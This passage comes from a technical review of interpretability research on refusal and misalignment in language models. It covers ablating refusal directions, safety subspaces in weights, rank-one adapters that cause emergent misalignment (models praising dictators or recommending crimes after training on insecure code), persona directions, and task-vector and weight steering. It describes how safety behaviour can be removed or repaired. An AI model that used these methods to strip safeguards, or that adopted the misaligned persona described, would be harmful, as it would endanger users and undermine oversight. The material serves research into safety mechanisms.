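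Nakamura removed the three strongest directions from the middle layers of each chat model to see which directions mattered for behaviour. Refusals of new harmful requests fell from 99% to 0% in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama. Removing three random directions left refusals at 94% or more. Removing one direction was enough in Gemma, but it took about ten in Qwen and about 20 across a wider range of layers in Llama. Removing only the second-strongest direction in Llama had almost no effect, so a direction's strength was a poor predictor of its importance.

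These counts are compatible with the single direction that Arditi and colleagues found. Nakamura ordered the directions by their energy in a difference that includes much besides refusal, and removed them from only some of the layers. It may take twenty of these directions to cover one direction chosen for its connection to refusal. The counts are therefore better read as upper limits on the number of directions refusal depends on.

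### What safety training writes into the weights

Activations show where refusal appears but not how training produced it. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) examined the weight update. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each input combines a task with something to apply it to. Whether an input counts as unsafe depends on the combination, just as designing a bomb is unsafe but designing a bicycle or describing the history of bombs is not. They compared three kinds of safety training, each of which taught the models to answer every unsafe input with the same "null" token.

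They examined the updates to the first MLP matrix in each of the last two layers. The write directions lay mostly outside the space of outputs that the original matrix could produce, much more so than after ordinary fine-tuning. A few of the read directions responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones, much like the read direction v in the made-up example near the beginning, which tracked how harmful a request looked.

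As training progressed, the activations for safe and unsafe inputs separated into two clusters. One direction came to account for nearly 62% of the variance in the unsafe cluster, compared with 12% for the strongest direction in the safe cluster. Inputs that evaded the safety training produced activations much like those of safe inputs, so the update barely affected them. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B by comparing the base and chat versions. These comparisons capture every change from chat training, so they are weaker evidence about safety training alone.

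### Repeated opening words

Labunets suggests that refusal becomes so concentrated because refusals often begin with the same stock phrase, and learning the same first word many times pushes the model in nearly the same direction each time.

Suppose that training teaches the model to begin a reply with token t. The gradient of the training loss with respect to the last layer's activations is

g = Σₖ pₖwₖ − wₜ

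where pₖ is the probability that the model currently gives to token k, and wₖ is the vector that the model uses to score that token. If every refusal begins with the same token, every gradient contains the same term, −wₜ. The gradients will then be similar unless the model's predictions vary a lot between requests.

Stable rank can measure how varied the refusals' openings are. It is calculated from a matrix with one row per refusal and one column per token, where each row has a 1 under the refusal's first token and 0s elsewhere. The columns are perpendicular, so the singular values are the square roots of the number of refusals that begin with each token. With N refusals, the stable rank is N divided by the count for the most common opening. For 80 refusals, it is 1 if all begin with "I", and 16 if they are split evenly among 16 openings. If 60 begin with "I", it is only 1.33, however varied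 the other 20 are. Adding a few unusual refusals to a repetitive dataset would therefore change the stable rank little.

This account would also predict the concentration that Jain and colleagues found, because their models learned to answer every unsafe input with the same token.

Labunets tested the idea on the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B. The first experiment, which involved no training, took 80 harmful requests that the model normally refuses with a reply beginning with "I" and paired them with refusals whose openings came from a pool of 1 to 16. The stable rank of the gradients rose with the size of the pool. It also rose as the gradients passed back through the model. At layer 7, one of the layers where the refusal direction works best, it was 1.9 to 2.5 times as high as at the last layer.

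The second experiment compared nine sets of 80 requests, chosen so that the recorded refusals in some sets had more varied openings than in others. Sets with more varied openings produced activations with a higher stable rank. In those sets, removing the refusal direction increased harmful answers less and reduced refusals slightly less. However, the sets contained different requests, so differences in subject could also explain the result.

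The third experiment avoided this problem by using the same 40 harmless chemistry questions throughout. Labunets trained separate copies of the model to refuse them with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, each used equally often. The copies were compared at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and removing one direction reduced their refusals less. This is the best evidence that the wording of refusals affects how easily they can be removed.

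The experiment used only one small model, which already refused harmful requests, so the new refusals may have partly reused the old mechanism. Labunets did not try removing several directions from these models and considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence. The theory explains only part of the refusal direction. When Labunets calculated how small training steps would change the activations at layer 7, the strongest direction of that change had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 to the refusal direction.

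### Restoring refusal with one example

If refusals share a few directions, a very small amount of training might restore them. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several chat models on 100 harmful examples, which raised the ASR of Llama 3.1 8B from 1.5% to 95.5%. They then trained the damaged model on a single exchange in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and the model declines, and the ASR fell to zero. The same repair reduced the ASR of Mistral 7B from 98.5% to 16.4% and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 98.8% to 10.0%, both lower than before the harmful training. In other runs that mixed harmful examples with ordinary tasks, the repair hardly affected performance on the tasks.

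In tests on Llama 2 7B, using a general refusal as the example reduced the attack success rate from 95.2% to between 0% and 0.3%, while using a refusal about malware reduced it only to 16.4%.

Zhang and colleagues explain the repair by the low rank of the safety gradient. Across four models, the gradient's strongest 10 directions held 75% to 90% of its energy, and the strongest 20 held 86% to 95%. A correction limited to 20 directions per matrix restored safety to its original level. This result supports a low-rank account of safety, but not a rank-one account.

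Some of this concentration would appear in a short exchange on any subject, because each token adds only a rank-one piece to the gradient, so few tokens produce a low-rank gradient. The reported spectra also have a small tail beyond 100 directions, which may come from longer inputs or rounding. Measuring the gradient of an equally short exchange on another subject, such as cooking, would show whether safety gradients are unusually concentrated.

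In a more informative measurement, Zhang and colleagues compared the directions in the gradient from one refusal with those in the average gradient over a set of refusals. The score is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space. Three general refusals scored between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the model. Different refusals therefore seem to push the weights in similar directions, although the score expected by chance rises with the number of directions included.

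### Whether safety has directions of its own

A repair that leaves ordinary abilities intact suggests that safety might have its own subspace, a set of directions that affect safety and little else. If so, developers could protect that subspace during fine-tuning or restore it afterwards. Two studies reach opposite conclusions about whether such a subspace exists.

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, argue that a separate safety subspace exists. They started with a safety vector, the difference between a chat model's weights and those of a copy fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Adding the whole vector to a model that has lost its refusals can restore many of them, but it can also damage other abilities. To limit that damage, they recorded the outputs of each weight matrix as the chat model refused 128 harmful requests, found the strongest directions in those outputs, and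 kept only the part of the vector that changes outputs along those directions.

Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned to classify news articles, using training data that included some harmful examples. The fine-tuned model refused only 4% of the harmful requests in one test set and classified 86% of articles correctly. Adding the whole safety vector raised refusals to 51% but cut accuracy to 69%. Adding the filtered vector instead raised refusals to 100%, with 85% accuracy.

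Zhou and colleagues' most direct evidence that safety is separate from general ability comes from a second experiment. They fine-tuned the original Llama 3.1 8B chat model to resist attempts to get round its refusals, but this training also badly damaged its other skills. They then applied the same kind of filter to this update and compared it with DARE, a method that drops random entries of an update and enlarges the rest.

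| Version of the model | Harmful requests refused | Instruction following | Reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 81.7 | 68.3 | 82.8 |
| Whole update | 98% | 35.0 | 20.0 | 81.0 |
| Random entries (DARE) | 98% | 45.9 | 20.0 | 81.0 |
| Filtered update | 98% | 81.9 | 68.5 | 84.5 |

DARE kept the improvement in refusals but also most of the damage, as we would expect from a method that preserves an update's average effect. The filter kept the improvement without the damage. The DARE result also shows that a random subset of an update's entries can be enough to change a model's refusals.

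The filtered update is also smaller, though, which might explain the result, as with the truncated adapters in AuditBench. Shrinking the unfiltered update to the same size, or filtering it with the same number of random directions, would test this. The benchmarks in the table also don't measure whether the model refuses harmless requests, which it might do more often when refusal is strengthened.

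Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a safety subspace in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its chat version and took the strongest write directions of the difference. They did the same with versions of the base models that they had fine-tuned only on safe replies. If these directions were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should depend on them more than harmless fine-tuning does.

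They fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems, on harmful examples, or on a mixture that was 20% harmful. They then kept only the part of each update that lay along the alignment directions, and compared the result with keeping the part along random directions. The proportion of the update's energy kept was about the same for alignment and random directions, and for mathematics and harmful updates. But keeping the part along the alignment directions preserved more of both what the models had learned about mathematics and their harmfulness.

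The table gives results for Qwen2.5 models trained on the mixture, with half of the directions kept. Accuracy is measured on a set of mathematics problems, and harmfulness is scored from 1 to 5.

| Model | Accuracy, alignment directions | Accuracy, random directions | Harmfulness, alignment directions | Harmfulness, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 55% | 52% | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| 3B | 65% | 64% | 1.69 | 1.57 |
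| 7B | 75% | 75% | 1.60 | 1.48 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions matter for learning in general and are not specific to safety. The results for the smallest model fit this conclusion well. In the largest model, the alignment directions increased harmfulness without improving accuracy. This suggests some specialisation, but the differences are small and could be due to chance.

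Removing the alignment directions from the mixed updates reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as removing random directions, and it reduced mathematical ability faster. A developer who used this filter on a contaminated fine-tune would lose some of the useful training along with the harmful part.

Another test compared the strongest directions of different updates without running the models. In the ordinary chat models, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment update. In the models trained only on safe replies, the mathematics and safety updates overlapped most. Every pair overlapped more than expected by chance.

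This is in tension with a claim by Zhang and colleagues that the main directions of the safety gradient are nearly opposite to those of harmful gradients. The overlap measure ignores signs, so two updates in opposite directions along the same axes would score close to 1. If harmful training mainly reversed safety training, Ponkshe and colleagues should have found the greatest overlap between those two updates. But the gradient of one refusal may differ from the total weight change from a whole training run, which also changes style and knowledge.

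Ponkshe and colleagues extend their conclusion to activations, because activations for harmful requests from two datasets did not always overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics problems. But this doesn't rule out a refusal direction. If two kinds of request share 99 of their 100 strongest directions, their overlap is at least 0.99, even if the remaining direction separates them perfectly. The weight experiments didn't test single directions either. Their smallest subspace contained 1% of the available directions, or about 35 for a square matrix in Qwen2.5 7B.

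The two studies make conflicting general claims, but their results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues found their directions in a model's outputs as it refused harmful requests, and used them to filter an update meant to improve safety. Ponkshe and colleagues found theirs in the difference between two sets of weights, which includes everything else that alignment training changed, and used them to filter later training on other material. An update along Zhou and colleagues' directions could strengthen a model's refusal with little harm to its other abilities, even if those abilities also use the same directions.

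Because benchmark scores stayed high, Zhou and colleagues infer that their subspace is isolated, but this shows only that one particular change within it was harmless. One test of isolation would be to project the weight updates from mathematics fine-tuning and harmful fine-tuning onto the directions that Zhou and colleagues used, with random directions as a control. If the mathematics update lost almost all its effect while the harmful update kept most of its effect, that would be good evidence for a separate safety subspace. If both kept similar proportions, the subspace would be useful for repairing refusal but not specific to safety.

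## Rank-one adapters that make a model broadly misaligned

Training an adapter at rank one is a cleaner test of whether one direction is enough than truncation, because the training can use only one direction. The best-known result of this kind concerns broad misalignment, a much wider change than the loss of refusal.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code, without any mention of the security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes. This spread from a narrow harmful task to broadly harmful behaviour is called emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

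A judge model usually scores each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes incoherent text. The misalignment rate depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance (reported in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*).

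### One adapter and nine

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made a model broadly misaligned with a single rank-one adapter. Their training sets included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, which are more openly harmful than insecure code. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used nine rank-one adapters and found that models fine-tuned in different ways represented misalignment along similar directions. The single-adapter result is stronger evidence than the nine-adapter result that one direction can be enough to cause broad misalignment.

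In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the single-adapter experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. Misalignment rose sharply, as in the original work, but they did not find the sudden turn in the adapter's direction that Turner and colleagues had linked to the onset of misalignment. A spike appeared around step 200 of the first training phase, but it didn't coincide with a change in behaviour and didn't return in later phases.

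At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the model's misalignment permanently. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. The adapter's effect therefore seems real but sensitive to superficial features of the data.

The adapter had only one direction but a large scaling factor. Rao and colleagues multiplied the product BA by 256 before adding it to the frozen matrix. For their rank-32 adapters, the usual formula would give a factor of 2.

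### What the read direction has to detect

A rank-one adapter adds σ(v·x)u to the matrix's output, so only the number v·x varies with the input. If v·x is large only for certain requests, the adapter contains a rule about when to misbehave. If it is nearly the same for all text, the adapter adds almost the same vector everywhere.

To measure how much of the adapter's output is constant, let m be the average of v·x over many tokens and s its standard deviation. The adapter's average squared output is σ²(m² + s²), and the constant part's share of it is m² / (m² + s²). This share is 94% when m = 4 and s = 1, so the read direction hardly matters, but only 6% when m = 1 and s = 4, so nearly all the output depends on the input.

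Evidence from related tasks suggests that adapters often behave like constant vectors. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B, using tasks that teach something indirectly. In one, a model learns to make risky choices and can then describe itself as a risk-taker. They recorded the adapters' outputs on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and nearly all the outputs lay along one line. Constant vectors trained from scratch worked at least as well as adapters, except on backdoor tasks, where neither method generalised well.

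Adding a constant vector to a model's activations can also make it less safe. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and averaged the resulting change in its activations over the coding requests. They then added three times this average to the original model's activations. The original model had given almost no harmful replies, but with the vector added it gave them in all 16 categories of request tested, and more often overall than the fine-tuned model did.

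However, those tests consist of harmful requests, so they measure the loss of refusal. Emergent misalignment appears mainly as harmful answers to harmless questions. Rao and colleagues ran StrongREJECT, one of the same tests, on their own misaligned models and saw little effect. The vector may therefore have weakened refusal without reproducing all the effects of fine-tuning on insecure code.

Some rank-one adapters probably do depend on their read directions. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that rank-one adapters recovered 73% to 90% of the reasoning performance of full fine-tuning. Adding their write directions as constant vectors gave inconclusive results, with noticeable effects only when the vectors were more than 50 times the normal size of the activations. An adapter may need to act at particular moments to improve reasoning, but not to change a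 model's general character.

### Misalignment falls as rank rises

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found that adding directions beyond the first made a model less misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of four different ranks and sampled 800 replies from each resulting model.

| Adapter rank | Misaligned, all replies | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Coherent replies | Insecure code |
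|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% | 5.4% |

Models trained on code sometimes answer ordinary questions with code, which could hide their misalignment, but the misalignment rate also fell among prose replies. Separately, on the instruction-tuned model, 3.4% of replies were misaligned with rank-32 adapters and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. This difference held in repeated runs and across several learning rates. The table comes from one run per rank, so the differences between neighbouring ranks could be noise, but the drop from rank 1 to rank 64 is probably too large to be noise.

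The pattern did not hold in smaller models with 14 and 7 billion parameters, where misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Rao and colleagues did misalign a 14-billion-parameter model with rank-one adapters trained on financial advice, which suggests that insecure code is weak training data for models of that size. Nadaf's results fit this reading. After full runs on the 14-billion-parameter model, insecure code gave misalignment rates of 1.8% to 5.2%, while the supposedly harmless educational version gave 4.5% to 8.0%.

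Drake and Eberstadt also measured whether fine-tuning moved the model's activations towards misalignment. They computed a "persona direction" by subtracting the average activations on aligned replies from those on misaligned ones. The cosine similarity between this direction and the total change in activations was 0.17 at rank 1, 0.11 at rank 32, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 under full fine-tuning. The rank-1 and rank-32 adapters changed the activations by roughly the same amount, so the size of the change doesn't explain their different similarities.

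The negative value for full fine-tuning seems to come from the training method, because full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the model away from the persona direction, by nearly the same amount. The reversal is therefore little evidence of how the model learned to write insecure code.

### Transplanting and inverting the direction

To test whether the persona direction causes misalignment, Drake and Eberstadt took it from one fine-tuned model and added it to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining. In the largest test, they added it to the base model, and 3.55% of replies were misaligned, compared with 0.55% with nothing added, 0.90% with a random direction of the same size, and 0.38% with a direction for sentiment. Misaligned replies appeared on all eight questions. In three repetitions with separately trained source models, the average was 2.8%, compared with about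 1.1% for random directions. A fourth source model gave too few misaligned replies to calculate a direction.

The transplant is good evidence that the direction has a causal role, but the effect is small, and the transplant failed in two instruction-tuned recipient models. Because a transplant adds a constant vector, it also doesn't test an adapter's read direction.

Removing the persona direction had a larger effect. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 21.4% of the model's replies were misaligned. Projecting the model's own persona direction out of a band of layers reduced the rate to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. Removing the direction found with insecure code didn't reduce the rate, which is hard to reconcile with a single universal direction for misalignment.

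The most surprising result came from subtracting the persona direction during training, rather than reversing the sign of a finished update. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, this raised misalignment from 24% to 50%. The increase appeared in all three repetitions, while random directions left the rate at or below its usual level. Drake and Eberstadt think training compensated for the subtraction by pushing harder towards the persona.

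They also steered a model towards the persona while training it on insecure code, and this produced no more misalignment than steering in a random direction. They conclude that pushing a model along the direction during training cannot create broad misalignment. Another possible explanation is that when steering already supplies the persona, the model has less pressure to learn it, so the persona's effect should disappear when the steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt cite earlier work that uses this method to prevent unwanted traits.

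### Whether lack of room forces a model to reuse a direction

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the effect of rank to what each kind of update can learn. They argue that an adapter with few directions cannot build a new mechanism for writing insecure code, but it can make the model behave more like a malicious character the model already represents. This makes insecure code more likely, and the character then also appears in answers about everything else. In their account, full fine-tuning can build a separate code-writing mechanism, so the model can learn to write insecure code without becoming more like the character.

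Two measurements support this account. Before training, moving the 32-billion-parameter model along the persona direction reduced its error on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52. After full fine-tuning, the slope was −0.004, so the shortcut no longer helped. The model also showed no misaligned phase during full fine-tuning, with misalignment of at most 0.75% at every checkpoint, even early on, when most replies were still prose.

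But the slope on secure code was −0.37, so about 70% of the benefit was unrelated to the flaws. Adapters trained on secure code barely moved along the persona direction, even though it appeared to offer a shortcut. The slope alone therefore doesn't predict which training data will lead to reuse of that direction. The rank-1 model also wrote insecure code only 1.4% of the time, less often than the rank-64 model, so if it adopted a malicious character in order to write insecure code, it still rarely wrote any.

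Broad misalignment doesn't require a lack of room either. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the same 32-billion-parameter model's replies misaligned, and OpenAI researchers have misaligned GPT-4o by full fine-tuning on insecure code. To explain these cases, Drake and Eberstadt propose that the outcome also depends on how close the training task is to general misalignment, and that a close enough task produces misalignment however much room there is. This is plausible, but their direct measure of closeness barely distinguishes medical advice from code, and they offer their explanation of the GPT-4o result only as a hypothesis.

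Training does not necessarily use the extra capacity of a higher-rank adapter. The rank-64 adapters that Wang and colleagues studied could have written along 64 directions but wrote almost entirely along one. Although the tasks were different, the result suggests that training may favour a simple solution even when a more complicated one is available.

Limited adapter capacity isn't enough to explain broad misalignment, because a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with a rank-1 adapter didn't become misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt found that moving along the persona direction didn't reduce that model's error on insecure code, so reusing the direction wouldn't have helped with the task. The explanation therefore requires both limited capacity and a useful existing direction. One could test the role of capacity by holding the rank at 1 and varying the difficulty of the narrow task. If limited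 capacity causes the reuse, a task simple enough for one direction to solve should produce little broad misalignment.

### Selecting a behaviour or containing it

If the reuse explanation is right, a rank-one update selects a behaviour that the model can already produce. The content of the answers probably does come from the original model, because the update is too small to hold much knowledge about crimes or dictators. Qwen2.5-14B's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, so a rank-one update to a square matrix of that width consists of 10,240 numbers, or about 20 kilobytes at 16 bits each. An update this small could still create a new connection between existing abilities, so we can't infer from its size whether a misaligned character existed beforehand.

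Nadaf tested this by looking for the character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model processed the same answers twice, once after instructions describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after instructions describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations between the two runs gave a small subspace, which was similar across four subjects. Adding a vector from this subspace to the original model raised misalignment from 0% to as much as 45.4%, with at least 98% of replies still coherent. Adding a random vector had no effect.

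Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random one left it at 27.5%. This is the best evidence so far that training relies on something already in the model. But the model also stopped giving bad advice on the subject it was trained on. Nadaf scored that advice on the same alignment scale, so anything that made the model more aligned in general would have reduced both the misalignment and the bad advice. A better test would check whether the model had learned specific false claims from the training data.

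When Nadaf instead removed the subspace from an already misaligned model, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared. If fine-tuning only selects an existing character, the drop should have been larger, unless the subspace captures only part of that character.

Other work also finds characters that predate the harmful training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a feature that pushes the original model towards misalignment when activated. The feature responds most strongly to pretraining text that quotes morally questionable characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) adjusted single features in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They could also return misaligned models to near their original rates.

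Yet fine-tuning on human-written documents that activated these features did not reliably misalign a model, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model wrote from the same material did. The character may therefore exist before fine-tuning, and training may only have to link it to the assistant's replies.

It is also unclear whether different training sets cause the same change in the model. Nadaf found that adapters trained on medical, financial and sports advice changed the activations in very similar directions, with a similarity of 0.90 against 0.11 for random adapters. Drake and Eberstadt adjusted for the tendency of activations to vary much more along some directions than others, and found similarities of only 0.03 to 0.27 between different training sets, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 between repeated runs on insecure code. The results don't directly conflict, because Drake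 and Eberstadt compared directions taken from misaligned replies, while Nadaf compared total shifts. But Drake and Eberstadt's result suggests that different training sets produce a range of related characters more than they trigger a single shared mechanism.

Even if an adapter selects an existing direction, the direction it writes to may be different. When Nadaf blocked weight changes along the persona subspace during training, misalignment hardly changed, at 26.6% compared with 26.7%. In three published adapters, only 0.3% of the update's size lay along that subspace, and subtracting that part didn't reduce misalignment. An adapter can apparently write something else that later layers turn into the persona.

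Replacing v·x in a misaligning rank-one adapter with its average value would help to show whether the adapter selects behaviour the original model already has or contains the behaviour itself. If the misalignment survives, the adapter contains no useful rule about when to misbehave and works by adding a fixed vector. If the misalignment disappears, the read direction contains part of the behaviour, and a constant vector taken from the original model could not fully replace the adapter.

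The other test is to ask the fine-tuned model to play different characters. If fine-tuning only selects an existing character, the model should still be able to play the others. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. If a rank-one adapter caused this damage and a fixed push of equal strength towards the persona did not, the adapter would be doing more than selecting an existing character.

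## What the sign and the size of an update contribute

Two updates that use the same directions can have different effects if they differ in size or sign. Rao and colleagues multiplied their rank-one adapter by 256 when they misaligned a model, so size clearly matters. The effect of sign is not always the obvious one, since Drake and Eberstadt made a model more misaligned by subtracting its persona direction during training.

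Four properties of an update are easy to confuse. Its subspace is the set of input directions it responds to and output directions it changes. Its sign along a direction determines whether it pushes the output towards or away from an output direction u when the input contains a direction v. Its magnitude is the strength of that push. The fourth property is the sign of the change to each weight, which can stay the same when the sign along a direction changes.

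Suppose two updates change only the four weights in one corner of a matrix:

```
         3   1              1   3
  A  =                B  =
         1   3              3   1
```

Both updates have singular values of 4 and 2, with input and output directions along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The table compares them with −A and 2A.

| Update | Singular values | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) | Cosine with A |
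|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2 | (4, 4) | (2, −2) | 1 |
| −A | 4, 2 | (−4, −4) | (−2, 2) | −1 |
| B | 4, 2 | (4, 4) | (−2, 2) | 0.6 |
| 2A | 8, 4 | (8, 8) | (4, −4) | 1 |

A and −A share a subspace and have opposite effects on every input. B has the same effect as A on (1, 1) and the opposite effect on (1, −1), even though both updates increase all four weights. The stable rank is 1.25 in every row, and the overlap measures in earlier sections would give each pair the maximum score. The cosine reflects the difference in sign but not in size, and the Frobenius norm reflects only the difference in size.

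### Reversing an update

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard method for changing an update's sign and size. The method puts all the weight changes from fine-tuning into one long list, the task vector τ, and sets the model's weights to θ + λτ, where θ is the original weights. Setting λ to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction.

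In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an older language model, on toxic online comments and then subtracted the resulting update from the original model's weights. The table shows the share of 1,000 outputs that a classifier labelled toxic. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Version of the model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
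| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic update subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random update of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |

The random update had no visible effect, so the reduction in toxicity depended on the update's direction. Subtracting the toxic update also worked better than training on non-toxic comments. But adding the update through fine-tuning raised toxicity by 52 percentage points, while subtracting it lowered toxicity by only four, partly because toxicity started at just 4.8%.

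Subtraction also worked on image classifiers. For the largest model Ilharco and colleagues tested, it reduced average accuracy on eight tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on a control task fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random update left average accuracy on the eight tasks at 60.9%.

They chose λ by testing values on held-out data. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that later researchers have also benefited from tuning a separate coefficient for each task. A successful edit of this kind therefore shows that an update works with the right sign and a well-chosen size, but it does not show that the update's original size was right.

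### Subtracting one fine-tune from its opposite

An update contains much besides the behaviour the training was meant to teach. When half the labels were swapped in Altaf's preference experiment, the update's strongest directions still matched the original run's almost as closely as a repeat run's did. Subtracting a whole update therefore also reverses changes unrelated to the behaviour.

Contrastive weight steering is meant to cancel these shared changes. Experimenters prompt a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), then fine-tune one copy of the model on its answers, with the prompt removed. They fine-tune another copy on answers that show the opposite trait. If the two updates are c + t and c − t, where c is the shared change and t is the change specific to the trait, subtracting the second from the first gives 2t. Adding this difference to a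 model's weights should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken the trait. The cancellation is imperfect because two training runs also differ by chance.

The experimenters compared weight steering with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations. On sycophancy tests that differed more from the training questions than those in earlier work, activation steering had surprisingly little effect. Weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of answers as well as their tone. The experimenters also steered models towards an "evil" character and gave them multiple-choice ethics questions. Weight steering carried over better when the models answered directly. When the models reasoned first, activation steering produced more conflicts between the reasoning and the final choice than weight steering did.

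In another test, this time of refusal, the experimenters trained a model to always answer mathematics problems, then asked it harmful questions written in the style of those problems. A weight difference made from a narrow set of extremely harmful requests restored some refusals, but activation steering based on the same data did not. Mixing refusals into the mathematics training also generalised surprisingly far.

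The output of each block is x + W₂F(x), where x is the residual stream entering the block and W₂ is the block's last matrix. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) proves that changing W₂ affects only the second term, while linearly transforming the block's output affects both terms in the same way. Neither method can therefore produce every change that the other can. Activation steering is usually more limited still, because it adds a constant vector that cannot vary with the input at that point in the model.

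These results support the idea that traits have signed directions in weight space, but the main comparison used only one form of activation steering, and the tests for side effects were narrow. The results also don't show that one direction per matrix is enough, because the updates were adapters, and the difference between two adapters can have up to twice the rank of either.

### The same singular values in random directions

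Altaf tested how much of an update's effect depends on its singular values. The post-training update turns the base version of Qwen3-0.6B into a chat model. Altaf replaced it with updates that matched its norm in each matrix but had random directions, then measured accuracy on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% |
| Base with a random Gaussian update (two draws) | 4.1%, 4.8% |
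| Base with the real singular values in random directions | 5.8% |
| Chat model (base with the real update) | 64.5% |
| Chat model with a random Gaussian update | 11.9% |

The random update with the real singular values has the same stable rank, top-1 energy share and norm as the real update in every matrix, yet it ruined the model. Many of the damaged base models' answers were cut off at the length limit, but only 7% to 8% of the completed ones were correct, compared with 63% for the undamaged base model. Perplexity would have been a misleading measure of this damage because the real update raised it more than the random updates did. On Wikipedia text, it rose from 18.1 to 33.1 with random updates and to 50.1 with the real one, because chat models are worse at continuing plain text.

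Keeping the real singular values made little difference, and the algebra suggests why. If an update's read directions are random, the average squared change in the output for an input x is

‖ΔW‖²‖x‖² / n

where n is the number of columns. This depends on the update's total energy but not on how the energy is divided among its directions.

Altaf's random updates did far more damage than the one Ilharco and colleagues tried, probably because they were larger relative to the weights. The norm of the real update to Qwen3-0.6B is 12.7% of the norm of the original weights. A random control therefore needs the same norm as the update it replaces, and its result may not hold for updates of other sizes.

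This experiment changed the directions and their signs together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sign. A better test would keep every uᵢ, vᵢ and σᵢ from the real update and reverse the signs of a random half of the pieces. B differs from A in the same way. If the model then failed, neither the subspace nor the magnitudes could be the cause.

### Making the whole update smaller

Some edits shrink only an update's weaker directions, on the theory that these matter least. Altaf tested one such edit, proposed by Wu and colleagues, which uses the entropy effective rank to decide which directions count as weak. In Qwen3-0.6B, this cutoff leaves 98.9% of the update's energy untouched. Altaf compared it with a cutoff based on stable rank, which shrinks directions holding 59% of the energy, and with multiplying the whole update by about 0.75, which gives the same norm as the stable-rank edit.

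Altaf sampled eight answers to each GSM8K problem. Pass@1 is the average share of correct answers, and pass@8 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

| Edit to the update | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 85.1% |
| Tail × 0.2, effective-rank cutoff | 62.3% | 85.3% |
| Tail × 0.5, effective-rank cutoff | 63.1% | 85.9% |
| Tail × 0.5, stable-rank cutoff | 62.9% | 86.9% |
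| Whole update × 0.75 | 65.8% | 87.8% |

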